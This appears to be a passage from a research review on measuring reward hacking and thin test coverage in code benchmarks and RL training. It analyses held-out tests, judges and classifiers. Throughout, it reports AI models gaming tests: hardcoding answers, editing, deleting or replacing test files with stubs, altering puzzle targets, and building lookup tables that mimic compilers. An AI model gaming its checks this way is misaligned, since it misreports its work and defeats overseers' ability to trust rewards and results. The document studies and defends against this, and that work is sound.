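The best-known early evidence of thin coverage is *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023). Their project, EvalPlus, expanded HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written problems, into HumanEval-Plus, raising the average number of tests per problem from 9.6 to 764, about 80 times as many. They had ChatGPT write about 30 difficult inputs per problem and automatically altered those to produce many more. The expected outputs came from reference solutions that they had rewritten and tested.

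On the extended tests, pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs passes, fell by up to 19.3 percent for k = 1 and up to 28.9 percent for k = 100. In a separate evaluation with one program per problem, GPT-4's score dropped from 88.4 to 76.2 percent. Two open models that had not beaten ChatGPT on the original tests did beat it on the extended ones, so using too few tests can also put models, or saved versions of one model, in the wrong order.

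Tests from working software have a different weakness. In SWE-bench Verified, a model must write a patch (a change to the code) to resolve each of 500 reported issues from 12 Python projects. The developers who originally fixed each issue wrote the tests to check their own fix, not to catch every possible wrong one. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a database password must be converted to text. The tests only tried passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

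Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how often an attacker can write a deliberately wrong patch that passes a task's tests. The attacker, Claude Sonnet 4, had three rounds to learn from its failures on SWE-bench Verified and succeeded on 14 of 49 tasks, or 28.5 percent. On R2E-Gym, a collection of repair tasks for training, it had one attempt per task and succeeded on 4 of 16, or 25 percent.

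Both samples are small, and the first covers only 2 of the 12 projects. With 16 tasks, the true R2E-Gym rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 50 percent. Rajan ran the patches to confirm that they passed, but the evidence that they were wrong seems to be mainly that the attacker had tried to make them wrong. The figures also count tasks where a wrong patch can pass, so they are weak evidence of how often a policy will write one.

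Rajan tried to address that last step with the results of 134 published systems. After adjusting for difficulty, the systems scored 14 points higher on the 14 vulnerable tasks than on the other 35. The reported uncertainty of about 2 points either way seems far too small, because all the systems attempted the same 49 tasks. With so few tasks, the standard error of the difference could exceed 10 points however many systems are included.

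Other researchers rechecked patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, first ran every test in each project, because the benchmark runs only the test files that the original fix changed. They then had a model look for tests on which the patch and the developers' reference patch behave differently. Yu and colleagues generated tests for code that the fix affects, and more tests to catch plausible but wrong patches. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, had a model search for tests that the reference patch passes and Claude Opus 4.8's patch fails.

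| Additional check | Passing patches checked | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| All of the project's existing tests | 877 | 7.8% |
| Search for differences from the reference (Wang and colleagues) | 877 | 29.6% |
| Strengthened tests (Yu and colleagues) | 11,041 | 19.8% |
| Search for differences from the reference (Ma and colleagues) | 425 | 31.5% |

The 7.8 percent is the most reliable of these figures, and the problem it measures is the easiest to fix. The developers had already written the tests that caught those patches, so fixing it only requires running those tests as part of the benchmark.

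The other checks partly measure how much a patch differs from the reference, and a different patch can still be correct. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of their 260 differing patches. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51, so anywhere from 29 to 95 percent of the inspected patches could be wrong.

Competition test suites accept fewer incorrect programs. Xie and colleagues examined 20,375 submissions that AtCoder had accepted and confirmed bugs in 589 of them (2.9 percent) using one agent's tests. All five agents together found bugs in 906 (4.4 percent). But human contestants wrote these programs, and a model in training may make different mistakes.

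### Correct programs that human-written tests reject

In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each candidate task for SWE-bench Verified, partly to remove unfair tests, but many remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent. Of the 138 tasks, 35.5 percent had tests that required details a correct solution did not need, and 18.8 percent had tests that checked for behavior the task description never mentioned.

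One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. Another task comes from a change that fixed three issues. Its description covers only one, but the tests check all three.

OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed, so 59.4 percent is too high an estimate of the share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark. But even if every other task were sound, the flawed ones would make up about 16 percent of the 500.

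OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the advice. In its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, reviewers using AI agents judged 200 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. These totals include tasks with weak tests as well as unfair ones. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) used a model and human reviewers to screen official tests, and kept only 461 of the same 731 tasks. It kept 278 of 300 tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual and 110 of 113 from DeepSWE, so the quality of official tests seems to vary a great deal between benchmarks.

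Reference solutions can be wrong too. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled unusual inputs and three were too slow. One, meant to check whether a date was valid, rejected the 31st of every month because it was missing a pair of brackets. None of the original tests caught this. Any test suite that takes its expected outputs from such a solution will reject correct programs.

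A test with a correct expected output can still reject correct code if the problem has several right answers. *CodeContests+* (2025) explains that the stored output is usually just one of them, so judging these problems fairly requires a checker, a program that accepts any valid answer. The software that reads the test results can also fail. Wu and colleagues describe an audit, UTBoost, in which fixing the code that read SWE-bench's test logs changed the verdicts on 79 patches in the Verified set.

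### What errors in the human suite do to the gap

With a, p and q as before for the policy and its reward tests, let p′ and q′ be the human suite's false-positive and false-negative rates. Subtracting the human suite's pass rate from the training reward gives

measured gap = (1 − a)(p − p′) − a(q − q′)

If the human suite is perfect, p′ and q′ are zero and the measured gap equals the true gap. Otherwise, the measured gap shrinks when the suite misses bugs and grows when the suite rejects correct programs.

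Suppose the policy writes 1,000 programs and 400 are correct. The reward tests accept all 400 correct programs and 180 of the 600 wrong ones, so the true gap is 0.18 and the true false-positive rate is 0.30. The last column shows the estimate of that rate, calculated as described earlier from the programs that fail the human suite.

| Human suite | Programs it accepts | Measured gap | Estimated false-positive rate |
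|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 400 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Misses the same 180 wrong programs | 580 | 0 | 0 |
| Misses 180 wrong programs, independently of the reward tests | 580 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Rejects 100 of the correct programs | 300 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

When both suites miss the same bugs, the gap is zero even though 31 percent of the rewarded programs are wrong. The gap is also zero when the suites miss equal numbers of bugs independently, but then the verdicts on individual programs reveal the problem. Of the 420 programs that fail the human suite, 126 pass the reward tests, which gives the correct miss rate of 0.30 for those tests. So a developer who records both verdicts can tolerate some missed bugs in the human suite, as long as the reward tests don't miss the same ones.

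Training can also make shared blind spots worse, because a policy earns full reward for a bug that both suites miss and nothing extra for one that only the human suite misses. If training raised the number of programs with bugs that both suites miss from 180 to 300 without producing more correct programs, both pass rates would rise from 0.58 to 0.70. The developer would see an apparent 12-point improvement and no gap between the two pass rates, while accuracy stayed at 0.40.

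Wrongful rejections can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose the reward tests are perfect and the human suite rejects a quarter of correct programs. If accuracy doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, the training reward rises from 0.4 to 0.8 and the held-out pass rate from 0.3 to 0.6. The gap between them doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 only because the policy writes more correct programs for the human suite to reject. The estimated false-positive rate is even further off, rising from 14 to 50 percent when the true rate is zero. It therefore improves on the raw gap only if the human suite rarely rejects correct programs.

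### Solutions the model has already seen

A model can learn about a test suite even if the suite is never used in reinforcement learning. SWE-bench's issues, fixes and tests are public, so they may be in the text a model is trained on before reinforcement learning. When OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, all three reproduced some of the reference patches or details of the task descriptions.

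Prior knowledge of a project helps a model most when the tests are unfair. One task's tests require a parameter called edit_only that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. While solving the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that the project had added a parameter with that name in a later version. A model that didn't recall this could write an equally good solution and fail.

Contamination can also make the reward tests look safer than they are. A policy that has memorized many of the solutions writes fewer wrong programs, which shrinks the gap. The same generated tests might produce a much larger gap on problems the policy had never seen.

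### Adding tests

Extra tests can catch incorrect programs that the existing tests miss, but a correct program that the existing tests wrongly reject will still fail. The extra tests should not come from the model that wrote the reward tests, because it would probably leave out the same cases again.

For competition problems, *AutoCode* (2025) builds tests from every possible small input, large random inputs, and inputs that make common wrong approaches fail. A validator program removes any input that breaks the problem's rules. *CodeHacker* (2026), which generates tests to expose errors in accepted solutions, also uses improved validators and checkers to avoid false verdicts.

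Xie and colleagues took each expected output from the agreement of eight accepted solutions, then discarded any failure that depended on an illegal input. This removed 1,094 apparently buggy submissions, more than the 906 they eventually confirmed. For the agent that found 589 bugs, they also withdrew 125 claimed bugs after a wider vote among 80 accepted submissions. Of those 125 claims, 123 came from a single problem on which the eight solutions had been misleading.

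Tests for larger software are harder to get right. Rajan had a model write tests to block the wrong patches found in the audit, and 65 of the 105 tests with a clear result (61.9 percent) rejected the reference patch. One test expected a function that encodes special characters to decode them. A second model, which read the tests without running them, rated 10 of 11 weak suites as repaired. Rajan then ran a sample of eight tests that the second model had approved, and six failed on the reference patch. Rajan repaired 9 of the 11 suites by running every new test on the reference patch first and asking for another when it failed. Current models may well write better tests than these, but the check is easy enough to keep.

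It does not catch a test that requires an incidental detail of the reference patch, since the reference always passes. Yu and colleagues used a model to remove such tests, but they still found some in 53 of the 500 tasks when they inspected them all by hand. They corrected those tests before calculating the 19.8 percent in the table above. If they had dropped the 53 tasks instead, the strengthened tests would have rejected 15.2 percent of the patches.

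Formal verification, in which a computer checks a proof that a program meets a precise specification, gives more trustworthy expected outputs. *VeriContest* takes its outputs from verified programs and provides about 246 tests per problem, but someone still has to get the specification right. Ma and colleagues produced specifications for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, using the reference patches and human-written tests as guides. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote its own specifications from the issue and the existing code, only 56 percent passed their audit. The rest failed mostly because they left out part of the required behavior, a coverage problem that tests also have.

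### Reading the disagreements

A person can instead read the programs on which the two suites disagree. This corrects for wrongful rejections, which adding tests cannot do. In the last row of the table of 1,000 programs, 280 pass the reward tests but fail the human suite, and 180 of those are actually wrong. A reader who checked a random 100 of the 280 would find about 64 percent wrong, with a standard error of about 5 points. Multiplying the measured gap of 0.28 by that share gives the true gap of about 0.18. The correction can be large in practice, since Zhang found that only about half of such disagreements were real bugs.

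Looking only at programs on which the two suites disagree misses the wrong programs that both accept, so a reviewer should also read a sample of the programs that both accept. If both suites accept the same 580 programs and 180 of those are wrong, a random sample of 30 would contain about nine wrong ones.

Manual review works better when the problem clearly defines a correct answer. People checked 203 of Xie and colleagues' findings on competition problems and overturned none. Software repairs are less clear-cut. In a study that Wu and colleagues review, five professional developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 118. It is better to put doubtful programs in a separate category than to force a verdict, and to calculate the gap twice, once counting them as correct and once as wrong.

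### Using fresh problems

Using problems published after the model's training data ends is the most direct remedy for contamination, but it doesn't improve the tests. Yu and colleagues also strengthened the tests for 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, whose designers had tried to avoid contamination. The stronger tests lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified. A lower score on new problems may also mean only that those problems are harder.

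New problems also often lack usable tests. Xie and colleagues collected 41 recent Codeforces problems and had to supply their own tests because the official ones were unavailable. OpenAI now favors paying experienced developers to write new tasks for evaluation. These writers can design tests that accept any correct solution and can keep the problems and answers private, but few model developers could afford this for more than a sample of their training problems.

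## Whether a gap on held-out tests shows gaming

Even a human-written suite with no mistakes can show only that some rewarded programs are wrong, not why. The policy may have made ordinary errors that the reward tests missed, or it may have found a way to earn the reward without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking or gaming. Better tests will catch ordinary errors, but a policy that rewrites its tests will get past better ones too, so the developer has to change what the policy can see and do during training.

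### Five explanations for the same result

Suppose a problem asks for the second-largest number in a list. The reward tests use only lists without repeated numbers, while one held-out test uses the list 5, 5, 3 and expects the answer 3. A program passes the reward tests and fails that one. There are at least five possible explanations:

| Explanation | In this example | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
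| Honest bug | The program sorts the list and takes the second number from the top, which is 5 | The code is a general method with an oversight |
| Special-casing | The program recognizes the lists in the reward tests and returns stored answers | It also fails on new lists without repeats |
| Tampering | The policy changed the test files so that any program passes | The program fails a clean copy of the reward tests |
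| Ambiguous specification | The problem doesn't say whether the two 5s count once or twice | Careful readers disagree about the answer |
| Faulty held-out test | The problem says to count repeats separately, so 5 is correct | The test contradicts the problem statement |

In every row the program passes one suite and fails the other, so held-out results alone cannot show which cause is responsible. *Countdown-Code* warns that failing hidden tests does not prove hacking.

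A developer can sometimes rule out a cause by checking what the policy could access. In the basic setup, the policy never sees the tests, so it can special-case only the examples in the problem statement or values it has learned through repeated reward. A coding agent, which works in a folder of files and runs commands, can often open the tests, run them and edit them.

### Held-out tests against a judge

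In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents that kind of access and compared several ways of detecting gaming. They gave 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming-competition collection, to three agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each agent had ten minutes in a folder containing the problem, a solution file, the test cases and the script that ran them. Without telling the agents, the researchers had held back a random 30 percent of each problem's tests, up to ten.

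They also checked whether the test files had changed, and had language models judge each final program. A person reviewed anything these methods flagged. They counted hardcoded answers and edited tests as reward hacking, and used a separate category, heuristic solutions, for shortcuts that work on many inputs but not all. For example, one program from Claude Code used brute force for inputs up to 3 and printed 0 for anything larger, on the guess that 0 was usually the answer.

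Nine of the problems had tests that rejected valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. On the other 145, the three agents made 435 submissions. Converting the published percentages to counts and adding the agents together gives:

| | Passed all tests | Passed visible tests, failed a held-out one | Failed a visible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate attempt | 258 | 4 | 132 |
| Hardcoded answers or edited tests | 1 | 2 | 2 |
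| Heuristic solution | 3 | 3 | 25 |
| Deleted the tests after passing them | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Nine programs passed the visible tests and failed a held-out one. Four were honest attempts, of which three were too slow and one missed an unusual case. Treating all nine failures as gaming would misjudge those four, or seven programs if using heuristics counts as poor work rather than gaming.

The held-out tests also missed most of the bad behavior. Of the 36 hacks and heuristics, 27 failed a visible test. These matter for counting what agents do, but they matter less for training because they receive no reward under a binary scheme. The other nine would have earned full reward, and the held-out tests caught five of them.

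The judges did better on these 145 problems. GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed none of the confirmed hacks. Whenever a program failed only held-out tests and GPT-5 called it legitimate, the human reviewers agreed. Gabor and colleagues conclude that held-out tests added little, and they relied on a single GPT-5 judge when they later tested more models.

That conclusion rests on few cases. The judges' error counts come from 308 submissions by Codex and Claude Code, with 12 confirmed hacks. People spot-checked only some of the submissions that no method had flagged, so a hack that every method missed would usually have counted as legitimate. The held-out tests were also weaker than a good human-written suite might be, because they were a random part of the same suite as the visible tests and had the same thin coverage. Three of Claude Code's heuristics passed both sets for that reason.

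A check for gaming can also miss incorrect programs. GPT-5 was right to call the slow programs legitimate, but they were still incorrect and would have earned full reward. Only the held-out tests showed that they were incorrect.

The results were different on the nine problems with bad tests. One problem calls for any pair of numbers that meets a condition. When the input is 1, any positive integer paired with 1 is valid, but the tests accept only 20250126 and 1, so hardcoding is almost the only way to pass. Of the 27 submissions on the nine problems, five passed the visible tests and failed a held-out one, and all five were hacks. A random split tends to leave the same fault in both sets of tests, so an honest program usually fails both and creates no gap. A human-written suite that is separate from the reward tests is less likely to share their faults, and its own unfair tests can produce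 a gap even when every program is honest.

### Gaming that leaves no gap

In one of the Gemini runs, the agent's first attempt to run the tests failed. The agent blamed the way the script handled input and output, edited the script, and also removed the time limit. The program it submitted was correct, even according to the original script, so it passed the held-out tests. A judge reading only the final program would have found nothing wrong with it, and the edit showed up only in the comparison of the test files.

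No correctness was lost in that case. In training, though, the reward would have made the agent's whole sequence of actions more likely, including the edit, and the next program it protected this way might be wrong. (The five runs in which Gemini deleted the tests are more innocent. It did so after passing them, apparently from a habit of cleaning up its own test files.)

A special case can also be too narrow for a held-out suite to catch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a task with a deliberate error in one test, which gave 0.153 as the value of an integral that is about 0.843. Opus 4 wrote a correct integration routine, then added a rule that changed the answer for that function and range, and disclosed the rule in its summary. The program is still correct for every other input, so it would pass a held-out suite that didn't include the same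 integral. When prompted to report incorrect tests instead of hardcoding them, Opus 4 did so.

Stolen answers are even harder to detect from test results, because an agent that finds the reference solution and submits it will pass any suite that the reference passes.

### Gaming or unfinished work

While Gabor and colleagues treat held-out tests as one detector among several, *SpecBench* uses them to define gaming. In its 30 tasks, agents build whole systems, from a data-format parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Most visible tests check one feature at a time. In a database task, for example, one test might join two tables and another might group rows. The hidden tests combine features, as in a query that joins two tables, groups the result by a joined column and then filters the groups. The specification requires such combinations, and a reference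 implementation passes both suites.

The "reward hacking gap" is the share of visible tests that a program passes minus the share of hidden tests it passes. *SpecBench* treats any positive gap as a sign that the agent gamed the visible tests. (Elsewhere in this discussion, a gap compares shares of programs, not tests.)

In one case, Codex clearly gamed the visible tests. Asked to build a C compiler, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a table. Its 2,900-line program looked up each input and returned the stored output. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure that managed the agent had already found a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones, but it selected the lookup table because its visible score was higher.

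Such exploits were rare. More often, the agent built each feature separately and the features did not work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones, because the code that grouped rows could not find columns that came from a join. This is better described as unfinished work, and the paper says it was not deliberate hacking.

Unfinished work can produce a large gap without any gaming. Suppose each feature of a model's program works 95 percent of the time, failures are independent, each visible test checks one feature, and each hidden test combines five. The program will pass 95 percent of the visible tests and 0.95⁵, or 77 percent, of the hidden ones. If a stronger model's features work 99 percent of the time, its program will pass 99 percent of the visible tests and 95 percent of the hidden ones. The two models are 4 points apart on the visible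 tests, but the gap between visible and hidden scores is 18 points for the first model and 4 for the stronger one.

The *SpecBench* results follow much the same pattern, with near-perfect scores on the visible tests throughout and smaller gaps for stronger models. *SpecBench* concludes that weaker models game the tests more, but the pattern would look similar if no model gamed them. The 90th-percentile gap also rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, but this could also happen without gaming, because larger systems have more features that must work together.

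A case study in *SpecBench* makes it hard to equate the gap with gaming. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision, working against a standard collection of more than 900 test programs. Nobody had optimized the compiler for the visible tests in *SpecBench*, so the gap could not have come from gaming them. It still passed 97.8 percent of the visible tests and only 83.3 percent of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all of the gap came from 61 hidden tests that check whether the compiler reports an error when given an invalid program. It passed more than 97 percent of the tests on valid programs that combined features. The compiler was missing error checks that its original tests had never required.

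An earlier version of the project used an even broader definition. It labeled 73.8 percent of attempts to speed up GPU code as reward hacking because the code ran faster in isolation but either failed or gave no speedup when used to train a full model. That label would cover a real improvement to a part of the program that was not slowing anything down.

A zero gap can mislead too. Some agents' C compilers had no gap because they did not work at all.

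In one experiment that helps explain the gap, the researchers added tests of combined features to the visible suite and kept the hidden tests the same. On a database task, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points, so the agent could do much of the missing work once the visible tests covered it. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed, which suggests that those combinations were simply difficult. A developer can repeat this experiment on a few problems to find out whether a policy cannot do the missing work or does only what the visible tests check.

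### Hidden tests beside a classifier

To test the Claude 4 models, Anthropic chose difficult coding problems from its training data where an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had tended to special-case the tests. It checked that each problem had a reasonable honest solution. It then measured how often the models gamed the tests, first with an automated classifier that read their outputs and separately with hidden tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives the same two rates for newer models.

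| Model | Flagged by the classifier | Failed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| *May 2025* | | |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 44% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4% | 12% |
| *February 2026* | | |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% |

The classifier and the hidden tests often disagree. If their rates are shares of the same solutions, at least 21 percent of Sonnet 3.7's solutions were flagged by the classifier but did not fail the hidden tests. At least two-thirds of the Sonnet 4 solutions that failed the hidden tests were not flagged, and some of those probably failed because of ordinary bugs.

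Gabor and colleagues object that Anthropic does not make clear which solutions its rates are based on and has published no evidence of the classifiers' accuracy. They also report that on a second version of the task set, the classifier flagged 14 percent of Sonnet 4's runs, while 5 percent of the runs failed the hidden tests. The same model can therefore fail the hidden tests more often than it is flagged on one set of problems and less often on another.

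The zeros for the two Opus models in 2026 do not mean that these models never game tests. When Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 deliberately impossible coding tasks, the classifier flagged 50 percent of them. With a prompt that forbade hardcoding and asked the model to report bad tests, the rate was 23 percent. Such tasks don't need hidden tests, because no honest program can pass the visible ones, so a pass is itself evidence of gaming. ImpossibleBench, a benchmark that Gabor and colleagues discuss, applies this principle by changing tests to contradict the specification.

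Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, uses classifiers to measure gaming during training itself. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, checked episodes sampled from every training step for attempts to get answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside the task, and assessed whether each attempt had earned reward. On a large family of agentic coding tasks, rewarded cheating occurred in about 0.06 percent of Mythos 5.1's episodes, compared with 0.12 to 0.44 percent for earlier models. The judge flagged attempts far more often, in roughly 20 to 28 percent of episodes on tasks that Mythos 5.1 shared with recent models. Anthropic cautions that whether such behavior is bad often depends on the context.

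A held-out suite could not have produced either figure, because stolen solutions pass it and a failed attempt to cheat may leave no trace in the final program. Even if every rewarded cheat failed the suite, a sample of 400 programs would have only about a one-in-five chance of containing a rewarded cheat.

### How far to trust a judge

Judges work best when the program is short and the hack is visible in the code, as with competition problems. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) presents a harder test, built from 517 records of conversations between users and coding agents, averaging 26 messages each. An AI agent generated the records, and three software engineers checked them. Slightly more than half contain a hack, and the prompts used to generate them asked for subtle hacks.

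The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45 percent when it read each record alone and 63 percent when it could compare several. The score averages two F1 scores, one for hacked records and one for clean ones. An F1 score reflects both missed cases and false alarms. Random guessing would score about 50 percent on evenly split data. Models had the most trouble with hacks they could recognize only by understanding the code's purpose.

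The comparison setup imitates a GRPO group, so a developer could try showing a judge all the programs for one problem together. Deshpande and colleagues found that judges did better when a larger share of the records were clean, so this method may work less well once most of a policy's programs use the same trick.

False alarms are a serious problem when gaming is rare. In an evaluation that Gabor and colleagues cite, the research group METR found that GPT-5 gamed 18 of 789 runs. METR's detection method missed 16.7 percent of the gamed runs and wrongly flagged 4.6 percent of the clean ones. At those rates, it would flag about 15 gamed runs and 35 clean ones, so a person would have to read the flagged runs before reporting a rate of gaming.

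Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded records slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. Developers should therefore be wary of using the model being trained, or a closely related one, as the judge.

### Finding the cause

A held-out suite is the right tool for measuring how much the reward overstates correctness, but a developer needs other checks to find the cause. The easiest of these can be automated. Rerunning every rewarded program on a clean copy of the reward tests shows whether tampering earned the reward. Comparing the test files before and after a run also reveals edits that didn't affect the result.

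To check for special-casing, the developer can hold back some of the generated tests for each problem, as well as the human-written ones. A program that passes the reward tests but fails many held-back tests from the same generator is probably fitted to the particular tests used for reward. If it passes the held-back generated tests and fails only the human-written ones, the more likely cause is something the generator tends to leave out, or a problem with the human-written tests.

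The number of held-out tests a program fails helps show whether it gamed the visible ones. In the experiment by Gabor and colleagues, the few honest programs that passed the visible tests but not all of the held-out ones each failed just one held-out test. A program made only of hardcoded answers would fail nearly all of them. But agents often mixed hardcoded answers with a general method, so a program that fails only one held-out test may still contain hardcoded answers.

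Someone still has to read a sample of the programs on which the two suites disagree. A judge can sort them first, but it needs to see the failing tests as well as the problem and the program. The judges in that experiment saw no tests, and GPT-5 missed two hacks in which the program matched an incorrect test, probably because the hacks looked like ordinary mistakes.

In the earlier example of 1,000 programs and a perfect human-written suite, 180 wrong programs earned the reward and the gap was 18 points. If a reader checked 50 of the 180 and found that 5 special-cased the tests, gaming would account for roughly 2 of the 18 points. The remedy would then mostly be better reward tests. Because some gaming leaves no gap, the reader should also check a random sample of the programs that pass both suites, looking at the agent's actions as well as its final code.

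Sometimes the task is at fault. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found by manual review that some computer-use tasks showed a login screen but gave no password, which rewarded the model for guessing one. A wider audit found that about half of its computer-use environments encouraged or allowed hacking, and Anthropic removed them from future runs until it could improve them.

Like the held-out tests, the judge's verdicts need to be kept out of the reward. Otherwise the policy can learn to write programs that the judge approves of, and a drop in the share of programs flagged no longer shows that gaming has become rarer.

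## When training reward and held-out correctness separate

How often a developer needs to run a held-out suite depends on how quickly a policy learns to earn reward for incorrect programs. Several experiments have tracked an independent measure alongside the reward for a whole run. In some, both rise together, while in others the reward keeps rising as the independent measure stalls (a plateau) or falls (a divergence). Step numbers are only roughly comparable across experiments, because the number of programs per step and the size of the policy change vary.

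### Cheating at a number game

*Countdown-Code* uses an arithmetic puzzle in which the policy must combine a few numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. The policy receives one file with the puzzle and a blank for the answer, and another with the code that checks the answer. It returns both files and earns the reward if the returned checker accepts the returned answer, so it can also earn it by rewriting the checker or changing the puzzle. The researchers separately recorded whether each answer solved the original puzzle and never used that result in training. This check is exact, so the gap between reward and correctness contains no errors from a faulty held-out suite.

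Of eight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters trained with GRPO, six got better at the puzzle without learning to cheat. The other two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat, and their true success rates stopped rising at about the point where the cheating began. In one case, the 3B model had to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. It tried a few sums, got 175, and changed the target to 175.

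In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on about 15,600 worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They kept only solutions that passed the checker, a common way to clean such data, but about 1.2 percent had passed because o4-mini cheated. The models still almost never cheated after fine-tuning, but that changed within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had been honest without the fine-tuning, reached cheating rates of 80 to 90 percent during training, and their true success rates fell. Llama-3.1-8B stayed honest, and two smaller models stayed below 20 percent.

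When the researchers retrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without the cheating examples, it hardly cheated, and its true success rate reached about 78 percent. Fewer than 200 bad examples had caused training reward and held-out correctness to separate. The same could happen to a developer who cleans fine-tuning data with the generated tests that later supply the reward, because any solution that exploits those tests will survive the cleaning.

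The proportion of cheating examples seems to matter more than their number. The researchers made smaller fine-tuning sets of 2,000 examples, with 5, 10 or 20 percent cheats, and models trained on higher proportions generally began cheating earlier. Llama-3.2-3B, one of the models that had stayed below 20 percent, now reached about 80 percent at every proportion. The large set had contained roughly 190 cheating examples, but 100 were enough in the small one.

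### One loophole, two speeds

Another environment uses programming problems from LeetCode. The grader calls a function named run_tests(), and if the policy's program defines a function with that name, it replaces the real tests. The prompt contains the function's name but no statement that the policy can replace it. The environment's designers trained Qwen3-4B on it for 200 steps with GRPO and also ran the original tests on every program.

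Before training, only 0.09 percent of the model's programs replaced the tests or tried to. The model learned to exploit this loophole after about 80 to 100 steps. By the end, about 79 percent of its answers to evaluation problems were wrong programs that passed only by replacing the tests. Another 14 percent were correct programs that also replaced the tests. A held-out suite would have passed these correct programs and missed part of the change in behavior. In some runs, they became rarer toward the end, and wrong programs that replaced the tests took their place. Models trained without the loophole did not learn to cheat.

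Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, adapted this environment for Phi-4-mini-instruct, with about 4 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They used medium and hard problems and gave 0.5 points for a program that compiled and 3 more for passing all the tests. Both models went through the same three phases in each of five runs:

| Steps | What the policy did |
|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | Often wrote its own tests, which its own program then failed |
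| 10 to 25 | Mostly stopped writing tests and tried to solve the problems, with little success |
| 25 onward | Replaced the tests with a function that only prints a success message |

Wu and Tang call the first phase failed hacking, but the policy may have begun by writing ordinary tests and only later learned that empty ones are rewarded. At step 5, for example, Llama wrote a sensible-looking set of checks for its own function, as a programmer might. On either reading, a developer who looked at step 20 would have seen test-writing in decline and might have concluded that the problem was going away.

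After training, Phi-4-mini replaced the tests in 99.9 percent of its answers when it could. When it couldn't, it solved 1.2 percent of the LeetCode test problems, compared with 15.2 percent for the same model trained without the loophole. Llama solved 1.9 percent, compared with 6.8 percent. Phi-4-mini also scored 11 points lower on HumanEval, so the harm was not limited to LeetCode. These comparisons show the loophole's effect, but Wu and Tang do not report scores for the untrained models, so we can't tell how far each model fell from its starting point.

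### A judge that is easy to convince

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on grade-school mathematics problems using the models' own verdicts. Each model wrote four answers to each question and judged each one without seeing the correct answer. It was then trained with direct preference optimization to prefer answers it had accepted over answers it had rejected. Zhou compared the final answers with the correct ones but kept the results out of training.

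The 4-billion-parameter model accepted 71.6 percent of its answers before training and 93.8 percent afterward, while its accuracy went from 20.9 to 20.2 percent. The two measures were already 51 points apart before training, which widened the gap to 74. Over five rounds of training, checked on a smaller sample, acceptance stayed near 90 percent and accuracy stayed flat, with no clear point at which the plateau began.

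Accuracy was low because Zhou had deliberately stopped the model from reasoning before it answered. The gap, (1 − a)p − aq, can never exceed 1 − a, so at 20.9 percent accuracy it could be at most 79 points, and the run came close to that limit. When the model could reason at length, on a related set of problems, it started at about 84 percent accuracy and the gap was 9 points. The same limit applies to generated tests. A policy that solves most of its problems cannot have a large overall gap, but it can still have a large gap on the problems it rarely solves, which the average may not show.

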